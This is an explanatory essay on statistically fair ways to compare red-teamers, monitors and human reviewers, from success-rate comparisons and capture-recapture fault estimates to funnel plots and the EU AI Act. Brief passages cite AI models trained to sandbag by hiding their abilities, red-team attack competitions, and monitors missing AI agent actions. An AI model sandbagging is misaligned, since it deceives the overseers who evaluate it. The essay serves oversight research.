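The share of attempts that succeed accounts for how many attempts each red-teamer made. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. One team may score each attempt separately, while another counts a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts works. If attempts are independent, a red-teamer who succeeds on 2% of them would score 2% by the first method and 64% by the second.

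### Giving two people the same target

The most direct way to compare two red-teamers is to give them identical copies of a target that nobody changes during the test, without letting either see the other's findings. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test close to this, in which ten professionals and several AI agents worked on one live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second overall, with nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid.

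Suppose A finds 14 faults and B finds 9, including 6 that both found. Their results differ only in the 8 faults A alone found and the 3 B alone found. If the two were equally able, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence that A is better, because one good idea often leads to several faults. Testing A and B on several targets is therefore better than giving them more time on one.

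When two red-teamers test the same system, first A and then B, the comparison favours B if B hears what A found, and favours A if developers fix faults before B starts. If the system happens to suit A's speciality, A will also look better than A would be on other systems.

Both people also need the same time and instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same AI attacker, changing only the instructions and the target model. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. They were also higher with very broad or very specific descriptions of the risk than with descriptions in between. People may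 respond to instructions differently than an AI attacker does, but a manager who gives two red-teamers different briefs can't tell how much of the difference in their results is due to the briefs.

### Rating people and targets together

When people attack different targets, a rating system can estimate each person's ability and each target's strength at the same time. The Bradley-Terry model treats every attempt as a match between the two:

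chance of success = a ÷ (a + t)

Here a is the red-teamer's ability and t is the target's strength, both positive numbers. The Elo system, familiar from chess, puts the same idea on a different scale, as *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((T − A) ÷ 400))

A red-teamer with a rating A of 1,500 has a 24% chance of succeeding against a target with a rating T of 1,700. This is the Rasch model from item response theory again, with targets in place of cases.

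Suppose A succeeds in 20% of attempts on a strong target and B in 50% on a weak one. A third person, C, succeeds in 10% of attempts on the strong target and 50% on the weak one. On the strong target, A's odds are 1 to 4 and C's are 1 to 9, so A's ability is 2.25 times C's. B and C do equally well on the weak target, so A's ability is also 2.25 times B's, a lead of 141 Elo points, although A's raw success rate is less than half of B's.

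LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) applies this to a public game in which players try to get AI models to say forbidden words. It rates players, models and prompts separately, and adds the model's and prompt's ratings to get the strength of the opposition. Ten models and 100 prompts then need 110 ratings instead of 1,000 (one for each model-prompt pair), so each rating draws on more attempts.

The Arena updates its ratings after every game, as Elo does, which gives recent results more weight. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such a running score never settles on the true value, even if there is one, whereas a model fitted to all the results at once does. An organisation with frozen targets should therefore use the fitted model. A running score makes more sense when people's skills are changing.

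Both versions assume, as the Rasch model does, that one person's advantage over another is the same on every target. If people choose targets that suit them, their ratings will be too high. If developers repair a target but keep its old rating, earlier testers will look too strong and later ones too weak. The comparison of A with B depends entirely on C, so a few lucky attempts by C could reverse it.

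### Credit for severity and novelty

One participant in Dziemian and colleagues' competition submitted 63 almost identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting all 63 exaggerates the achievement, but the idea worked too widely to count as a single success.

A score can give more credit for serious and original findings. Suppose a critical fault earns 10 points, a moderate one 3 and a minor one 1, and each variation on a fault the person has already reported earns a tenth as much. Someone who reports 20 versions of one minor fault gets 2.9 points, while a colleague who reports one critical and two moderate faults gets 16. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead reports separate figures for the number of distinct confirmed faults per unit of time, severity, novelty,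 the range of threats covered, the false positive rate and how often a fault can be reproduced. Separate figures make it harder to rank people, but they avoid hiding a choice of weights inside a single score.

The points are fair only if they match the real harm, and people who rate their own findings will tend to score them too high. Someone who doesn't know who found the fault should rate it. Part of the rating can come from testing whether the attack works on other models. The 44 attacks that beat the strongest model in the competition worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from one weak model worked on the strongest.

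Rewarding red-teamers for novelty can also be unfair to whoever finds a fault second. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI bug-hunter that found 126 vulnerabilities, 35 of them duplicates of known ones. A duplicate is worth little to the company. But if the first report was secret, finding the fault again may have taken just as much skill, so a score meant to measure skill should count it.

### Placing faults deliberately

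If developers place 20 faults in a system and a red-teamer finds 12, the detection rate is 60%. If the red-teamer also finds 30 natural faults, and these are as easy to find as the placed ones, the system had about 50 natural faults in total.

Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, relay an objection from John Musa and others that placed faults are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the method makes the red-teamer look better than they are and the system look safer than it is. If the red-teamer had found only 30% of the natural faults, there would have been 100 of them, and 70 would remain instead of 20.

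Realistic placed faults take a lot of work to make, so there are often too few to base a score on. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five AI models, some of them trained to hide their abilities. The team classified only one correctly in 160 person-hours, but five models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

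Capture-recapture needs no placed faults. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked. With two red-teamers, the faults the first one finds are the marked animals, and the faults the second one finds are the next catch.

Suppose A finds 20 faults and B finds 15, and 6 are the same. A found 6 of B's 15, or 40%. If A finds 40% of all faults, then A's 20 are 40% of the total:

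total faults = A's faults × B's faults ÷ shared faults = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together, A and B found 29 different faults, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. As a share of that estimated total, A found about 40% of the faults and B about 30%.

The estimate is rough. It would be 60 with five shared faults and 43 with seven. Chapman's estimate, which adjusts for small numbers, gives 47, with a 95% range from the 29 faults already found to about 67.

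The formula assumes that A and B search independently, that nobody changes the system between their searches, that every fault is equally easy to find, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same fault. Unequal difficulty is the most common problem. Suppose a system has 20 easy faults and 80 hard ones, and each person has an 80% chance of finding any given easy fault and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. A and B will each find about 24 faults, including about 14 that both find, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimate of about 42 faults when there are 100, so each person appears to have found 57% of them instead of 24%. Sharing hints also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the overlap.

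Other failures push the estimate up. If A and B divide the system between them, or a clerk records one fault as two because their reports describe it differently, the overlap shrinks and both people look less thorough than they are. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two automatic searches for citations, one by label and one by name. Writers usually use only one of these, so the searches overlapped little and the estimated total was too high. Pairing a person with an AI scanner could cause the same problem if they are good at finding different kinds of fault.

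Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method using inspections by NASA software professionals of documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five inspectors, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The two-person formula is therefore useful for showing that defects remain, but a poor basis for scoring either person.

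It gives no answer when nobody finds anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially if the red team had limited access or resources.

### Why a monitor's ordinary record is a poor guide

A monitor watching AI agents, or a security analyst watching a company's network, may face only a few real emergencies a year. Suppose there are two and the monitor catches both. Someone who catches only half of all emergencies on average would also catch both a quarter of the time.

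Missed events can also stay hidden for months. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a data breach, so a monitor could pass two quarterly reviews before anyone discovered a miss. Some misses are never discovered, because the monitor dismissed the only warning and nobody checked it again.

Sometimes the event isn't in the logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture, which estimates how many of AI agents' actions are missing by comparing the overlap between incomplete logs. In a test where the software carrying the logs repeatedly crashed, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs when the method had a record of the final state of the agents' environment, but in only 10 runs without that record. The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost a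 fifth more of the actions that the final state didn't reveal, the range was right only 19% of the time. Even a correct count shows only how many actions the monitor couldn't see, not how many of them were dangerous.

### Alerts that never reach the monitor

Many security teams use AI to close alerts it considers harmless before an analyst sees them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested such systems on 1,247 alerts, including 225 from attacks. All five existing approaches missed the same 26 attacks, so an analyst working behind any of them would have had no alert to act on for those attacks. A new system sent 23 of the 26 to analysts, though it still missed seven attacks in total. The share of alerts a filter sends to people means little without its miss rate, because dismissing real attacks also lowers that share.

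In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents. The paper puts the usual detection rate of experienced human analysts at 85% to 90%, although that figure doesn't come from the same incidents. Suppose an analyst works behind this agent and catches 90% of the 461 incidents it passes on. The analyst misses 46 and the agent 14, so the analyst never received 23% of the 60 missed incidents. Blaming the analyst for all 60 would lower their detection rate from 90% to 87%. The gap would be larger if the agent missed more incidents.

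Filters affect false alarms too. In a simulated security centre in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), AI screening cut the share of alerts that were false from 70% to 35%. An analyst who escalates one false alert in ten would then raise 3.5 false alarms per 100 alerts instead of 7, without getting any better.

Staffing also changes the results. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose analysts correctly identify 90% of the attacks they check. As the analysts' capacity rises from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts who check more real attacks mistakenly dismiss more of them. Since the analysts' skill doesn't change, the manager who decides how many alerts they check is responsible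 for that trade-off.

### Using drills

In a drill, the organisation stages a harmless imitation of a dangerous event, so it knows that something happened and when. A drill staged before the filter tests the whole system, so to test only the monitor, the organisation can send the evidence straight to the monitor's screen. In a made-up example, monitors A and B each face 40 drills staged before the filter, but A's filter removes more.

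| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | 40 | 40 |
| Evidence reached the screen | 30 | 38 |
| Detected | 27 | 30 |
| Detection rate, all drills | 68% | 75% |
| Detection rate when evidence was on screen | 90% | 79% |
| Misses with no evidence on screen | 10 of 13 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Detected within 10 minutes of evidence appearing | 24 of 30 (80%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| False alarms per shift | 1.2 | 0.4 |

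B has the higher overall detection rate, but A does better when each is judged only on the evidence they received. Most of A's misses are a reason to improve the filter, while most of B's are a reason to look more closely at B's work or screen layout. With so few drills, chance could easily explain the gap between 90% and 79%.

The clock for a monitor's time to detection should start when the evidence reaches the monitor. If an event begins at 2:00, the alert arrives at 2:40 and the monitor acts at 2:50, the whole system took 50 minutes but the monitor took 10. An average over only the detected events would reward a monitor who catches the obvious ones quickly and misses the rest. The table avoids this by counting a miss as a failure to detect within 10 minutes.

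One monitor's higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater readiness to raise the alarm. For reviewers, d′ can separate skill from strictness, but calculating it requires a count of the harmless cases they passed. Monitors watch continuously, so they have no obvious unit to count. False alarms per shift is a practical substitute if the shifts are equally long and busy.

It may be unclear whether a warning was "on screen" if it was on a page the monitor could have opened but didn't. If the job includes checking that page, the miss is partly the monitor's responsibility, so the organisation should record it separately from misses where the filter removed the evidence. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowing enough to notice a failure from having the power to intervene. A monitor who spots the problem in a drill but has no working way to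 stop the system should get credit for detecting it, and the delay that follows shouldn't count against them.

Drill scores usually overestimate real performance, for much the same reasons as scores on planted threats at airports. Holding drills at unpredictable times and basing them on real incidents reduces the problem. Monitors must also treat every alarm as real until someone confirms that it was a drill, because a monitor who mistakes an emergency for a drill could ignore it.

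## From a score to a verdict on a person

Luck affects reviewers' scores as well as monitors', even though reviewers decide far more cases. Suppose a reviewer makes 29 errors on a set of checked cases for which the risk model predicted 20, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.45. A manager who concluded that this reviewer is 45% worse than average could be wrong, because even an average reviewer rarely makes exactly the expected number of errors. If errors are fairly rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, here about 4.5. Out of 100 average reviewers, about three would make 29 or more errors by luck.

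In a team of 20 average reviewers, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does this badly. If the organisation scores them every quarter, it should expect two or three such results a year. Luck matters more when errors come in clusters, such as when a reviewer misreads one rule and then gets several similar posts wrong. If errors always came in pairs, about 8 in 100 average reviewers would make at least 29 errors.

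### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows how much variation to expect from chance. David Spiegelhalter set out its use for comparing institutions in 2005, and Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe how England's health regulator applied it. Each reviewer is a point, with the expected number of errors, E, on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical axis. A line at 1 marks average performance. Around it are two pairs of limits, which should contain about 95% and 99.8% of average reviewers:

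95% limits = 1 ± 1.96 ÷ √E

99.8% limits = 1 ± 3.09 ÷ √E

| Errors expected | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.31 to 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| 500 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 0.86 to 1.14 |

The reviewer with a ratio of 1.45 is almost exactly on the 95% limit and well inside the outer one. With 500 expected errors, the same ratio would be far outside both limits.

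Even with the plot, when many people are judged at once, some are likely to fall outside the limits by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in infection rates at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen fell outside the 95% limits, where chance alone would put about eight. They also criticise HealthGrades, an American rating system that used 90% limits and gave 10% to 15% of hospitals its lowest rating. Chance alone would put 5% there, so between a third and a half of those hospitals may have done nothing unusual.

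A point inside the limits doesn't prove that a reviewer is average, either. According to *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004*, moderate systematic differences can remain hidden there. If an average reviewer would be expected to make 20 errors on a set of cases, someone whose true error rate is 50% higher would land above the outer limit only about a quarter of the time.

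With large caseloads the limits can be too narrow. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, explains that risk adjustment is never perfect, so the real spread of results stops narrowing as volume grows. The usual remedy is to add the variance of the true ratios, τ², to the variance from chance:

wider 95% limits = 1 ± 1.96 × √(1/E + τ²)

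If τ is 0.1, the limits at 500 expected errors widen from 0.91–1.09 to 0.79–1.21. This protects people whose cases were slightly harder than the model predicted. But the extra spread may also come from real differences in skill, in which case a manager who widens the limits is treating those differences as normal. The manager is then looking for people who stand out from the team's usual variation, and may overlook that many people on the team need training.

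### Pulling a score towards the average

If most reviewers are close to average, a very high ratio from a few cases is probably part skill and part bad luck. Shrinkage estimates how much of it to believe:

best estimate = 1 + [τ² ÷ (τ² + 1/E)] × (ratio − 1)

In the example, 1/E is 0.05. If true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, τ² is 0.01, so the fraction in brackets is one-sixth. The best estimate of the reviewer's true ratio is 1 + 0.45 ÷ 6, or about 1.08. The reviewer has roughly a four in five chance of being worse than average, but less than a one in ten chance of being more than 20% worse.

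The answer depends on the amount of data and on how much reviewers really differ.

| Errors expected | Standard deviation of true ratios | Best estimate when the measured ratio is 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.29 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.30 |

The analyst can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the measured ratios and subtracting the variance that chance would produce. This estimate is very imprecise for a small team. With 30 reviewers, 20 expected errors each and a true τ of 0.1, the estimate of τ could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The analyst should therefore show the result for several values of τ.

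The method used to calculate a score can also change the result. In *Comparison of four methods for deriving hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Manktelow and Hofer (2012) obtained significantly different ratios from a single statistical model, depending on which of four recommended methods they used. An organisation should choose its method before it sees which overseers score better under each one.

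Shrinkage also makes a reviewer who really is 45% worse than average look nearly average until enough cases accumulate, and the people whose posts or scans that reviewer judges bear the consequences. That is a reason to collect more evidence quickly when a ratio is high, and to have a second person check some of the reviewer's decisions in the meantime.

Ignoring luck can also make a manager's response look more successful than it was. If the reviewer with 29 errors takes a training course that teaches nothing, the best forecast is that they will make between 21 and 22 errors on the next set of cases where 20 are expected. The apparent improvement of about 26% is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

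Targets based on one good period cause the opposite injustice. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases of a drug-resistant infection in one year and 23 in the next. The government used the 23 as the baseline for the trust's reduction targets. Over the next four years the trust had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, missing its target in the first three. A reviewer whose personal target comes from an unusually good quarter could fail in the same way.

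### How many cases are enough

To compare two reviewers' detection rates on planted cases, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number each must receive is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual error levels, which are a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good reviewers and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Telling an 80% detection rate from 90% takes 196 planted cases per reviewer, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. A reviewer who decides 3,000 cases a month, 2% of them planted, would need more than three months to reach 196.

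Comparing one reviewer with a fixed standard of 90% takes fewer cases, about 86 if the reviewer's true rate is 80%. Comparing all the reviewers with each other is much riskier. Twenty reviewers make 190 pairs, so a manager who tested every pair would find nine or ten false differences even if all 20 were equally good.

One person's ordinary work is rarely enough to judge them by, as mammography shows. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculated how many screens a radiologist must read before a typical result is reliably better than the benchmark. The recall rate required only 120 screens, but the cancer detection rate required 2,770 because cancers are so rare. American radiologists read an average of 1,777 screening mammograms a year, and their legal minimum is 480, while England requires 5,000.

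The researchers then examined three years of work by four radiologists at one American practice. Of the 12 annual detection rates, five were reliably above the benchmark of 2.4 cancers per 1,000 and seven were uncertain. Two radiologists had a year below the benchmark, and a manager who looked only at that year might have sent them for retraining. With all three years combined, all four were reliably above it. The practice was small, but the same calculation applies elsewhere.

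Showing that someone is below the benchmark can take even longer. By a similar calculation, a radiologist who finds only 1.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, half the benchmark, would need to read about 7,000 before the shortfall was clear, or four years' work at the American average. Combining several years of results makes the estimate more precise, but the radiologist's skill may have changed in that time. The paper suggests following up uncertain results with a test set that contains more cancers than usual.

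### Whether routing gives more evidence or less

The more problems a reviewer sees, the more precisely an organisation can measure their sensitivity. Routing raises the prevalence of problems in the remaining cases, but an AI that only takes cases away can't increase the number of problems the team sees. A reviewer therefore sees more problems only by taking a larger share of the remaining work.

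Suppose ten radiologists had divided Bernstein and colleagues' mammograms equally. The table compares the evidence about each radiologist without routing and with routing at the cut-off of 0.20. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and assume that someone later establishes the truth about every case.

| For each radiologist | No routing | All ten share the routed cases | Each reads as many cases as before |
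|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,423 | 2,901 | 11,423 |
| Cancers | 86 | 64 | 252 |
| Healthy cases | 11,337 | 2,837 | 11,171 |
| Margin of error for sensitivity | ±7.9 points | ±7.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Margin of error for specificity | ±0.5 points | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points |

If all ten radiologists stay and share the smaller caseload, the drop in volume is the larger effect for specificity, whose margin of error more than doubles. For sensitivity, the two effects roughly cancel. Each radiologist sees a quarter fewer cancers, but sensitivity is higher on the routed cases, and percentages close to 100% vary less by chance. However, each radiologist misses an average of 7 cancers instead of 15, so it is harder to tell whether someone misses 50% more than their colleagues.

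If each radiologist reads as many cases as before, because the team shrinks or takes work from other sites, the higher prevalence halves the margin of error for sensitivity and makes specificity only slightly less certain. These numbers come from about 17 years of screening at one site, so a verdict on one radiologist's sensitivity would still take many years.

### Watching a score over time

A manager who checks a score every month will eventually see a bad result by chance. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive periods. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a version for English hospitals:

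new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + 2 × (z − 1)]

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which errors exceed expectation. The suggested thresholds in the hospital system were a total of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. For the reviewer with 29 errors against 20 expected, z is 9 ÷ 4.5, or 2, so the total rises to 2. A second such quarter would bring the total to 4 and a third to 6. An average quarter lowers the total by 2, but it can't go below 0, so years of good work can't hide a recent decline.

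The thresholds must reflect how many scores the system monitors. England's regulator could monitor about 200,000 series at once, so it set its alert threshold at a result that chance would produce only about once in a thousand times. It still received about 30 alerts every quarter.

### What to check after a signal

Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004), in *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance*, warned that regulators read too much into death rates and then impose "capricious sanctions". Lilford and colleagues proposed a pyramid of explanations for unusual results. As *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* explains, inconsistent data are at the base because they cause the most variation. Above them come case mix, the organisation's structure, the process of care and, at the top, the individual. According to Mohammed and Stevens, Queensland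 in Australia built such a pyramid into its hospital monitoring. For reviewers, the order would be:

1. **Data.** Recheck the count and the reference answers, and see whether the errors made or the errors expected have changed.
2. **Case mix.** Look for difficulty that the model missed, such as a new scam or a run of referred cases.
3. **Queue and tools.** Check for a new cut-off, model version or interface, and see whether colleagues in the same queue also got worse.
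4. **Working conditions.** Look at quotas, session lengths, instructions and feedback.
5. **The person.** Have someone judge a sample of the reviewer's decisions again, and ask the reviewer to explain them.

A hospital trust in Shropshire shows why it helps to check the data first. Its mortality ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens found that deaths were stable but expected deaths had fallen, mostly at one of the trust's two hospitals. Staff there had begun recording fewer diagnoses per patient, which made patients look healthier even though their stays were getting longer. The trust's own review of patients' notes found no significant concerns about care.

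The strongest argument for acting on signals is the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. *Following Shipman* tested a monitoring system on 1,009 family doctors, and Shipman was one of 33 who set off its alarm. Most of the other alarms were probably due to poor data or to patients in nursing homes or hospices. The system would have helped to find Shipman, but treating its alarms as automatic verdicts would have been disastrous for the other 32 doctors.

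Hospitals can also use innocent explanations as excuses. Mid Staffordshire repeatedly blamed its mortality alerts on coding before investigators found serious failures in care. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed 154 alerts that the regulator asked hospitals to investigate. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases and coding problems in 50%; some found both. They blamed case mix alone in 2%. In 25% of cases, they thought the failings might have affected patients.

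These figures don't show that 69% of the alerts were right, because there was no comparison with hospitals that had no alert. The English regulator's inspections did have a comparison group. In 2006, when trusts claimed to have met a standard, inspectors rejected 26% of the claims at trusts the data marked as high-risk and 13% at trusts chosen at random. The data helped to find problems, but inspectors also found them where nothing looked wrong.

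A fair investigation of a reviewer needs the same kind of comparison. The organisation can mix 100 of the reviewer's decisions with 100 by colleagues who work the same queue, remove the names, and have an independent panel judge them all. Each earlier step needs a deadline, so nobody can delay the investigation indefinitely by blaming the data.

The idea behind the pyramid, that individuals contribute least, is a rule of thumb from hospital care and may not hold for reviewers. Among the veterans' radiologists, skill explained most of the variation in missed pneumonia. I would still keep the pyramid's order of checks, because the early ones take little effort and wrongly blaming a person is hard to undo.

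### Feedback, pay and dismissal

A score that is too uncertain for a verdict can still be useful as feedback. A reviewer who sees that most of their errors involve sarcasm can read more examples of it, which does little harm if the pattern was due to chance. Feedback should include the cases themselves and the margin of error. The organisation should not later use the same scores as grounds for dismissal, because that would give reviewers a reason to protect their scores instead of learning from them.

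Decisions about pay need much stronger evidence. If the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each person has 20 expected errors, only a sixth of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, and a bonus for the best tenth of the team would mostly reward luck. For 70% of the variation to reflect lasting differences, each person would need about 233 expected errors, and for 90%, 900. If an average reviewer errs on 12% of routed cases, this requires roughly 1,900 and 7,500 checked decisions per person, and few organisations will have that many recent ones.

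Dismissing a reviewer requires fresh evidence as well as a large sample. Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish an exploratory stage, when a statistic points to a possible problem, from a confirmatory stage, when carefully checked data can become evidence in a formal review. An organisation that picks out one reviewer because of 29 errors can't treat those errors as independent confirmation. It should decide in advance how many new cases to check and what result would count against the reviewer.

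Even an investigation can hurt someone's reputation. Lilford and Pronovost argue that a public inquiry into a hospital is already a sanction, because reviewers who expect to find faults look for them with subjective methods. The early checks on one person's score should therefore be private, and can be done without the person's name. Deliberate misconduct, such as inventing decisions without opening the cases, is different because the organisation can prove it from its logs without estimating average skill.

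### What the person can see and contest

A reviewer can't answer a bare ratio. Before a score affects pay or employment, they should be able to see:

- the cases behind it, with their own decisions, the reference answers and who or what supplied those answers
- the number of errors expected, the factors in the model and any cases left out
- the margin of error, the shrunken estimate and the spread of colleagues' scores without names
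- any changes in routing, quotas or tools during the period

Reviewers should be able to challenge a reference answer, a difficulty rating or an exclusion before someone who doesn't report to their manager. Suppose the reviewer with 29 errors shows that four of the reference answers were wrong. The count falls to 25, and the ratio of recorded to expected errors falls to 1.25. About 16 in 100 average reviewers would have a ratio at least that high by luck. But the organisation should correct the same kinds of mistake in everyone's records, or the people who complain most would get the best scores. If a tenth of the team's recorded errors also turn out not to be errors, the expected number falls from 20 to 18 and the reviewer's ratio rises to 1.39.

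Planted cases are harder to disclose, since a reviewer who sees one will recognise it next time. The organisation can show them to reviewers after it stops using them, or let an independent representative inspect them. If neither is possible, it shouldn't use those cases against anyone.

### What the EU AI Act says

The European Union's AI Act classes some workplace AI as high-risk, so its providers and the employers who use it must meet extra requirements. Under *Recital 57*, this includes AI used to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, to monitor or evaluate workers, or to decide on promotions and dismissals, because these systems can affect workers' careers, livelihoods and rights.

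The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A law firm's system is high-risk if it assigns work to associates using a score based on their turnaround times and responsiveness. A tutoring platform's system is also high-risk if it suspends tutors whose performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A system that tracks parcels to find delivery errors is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. A system that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training is not high-risk either.

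By these examples, AI would probably be high-risk if it sends the hardest posts to the reviewers with the best past accuracy, or if it scores reviewers for their managers. It probably would not be high-risk on this ground if it uses only a post's content to decide whether a person should review it, then assigns the post to a reviewer at random. Routing posts by reviewers' language skills is a less clear case, because a skill could count as a personal characteristic.

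These rules do not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, the date set by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the date covers employment. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

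Once the rules apply, Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Neither article specifies how many errors are enough for an employer to judge someone.
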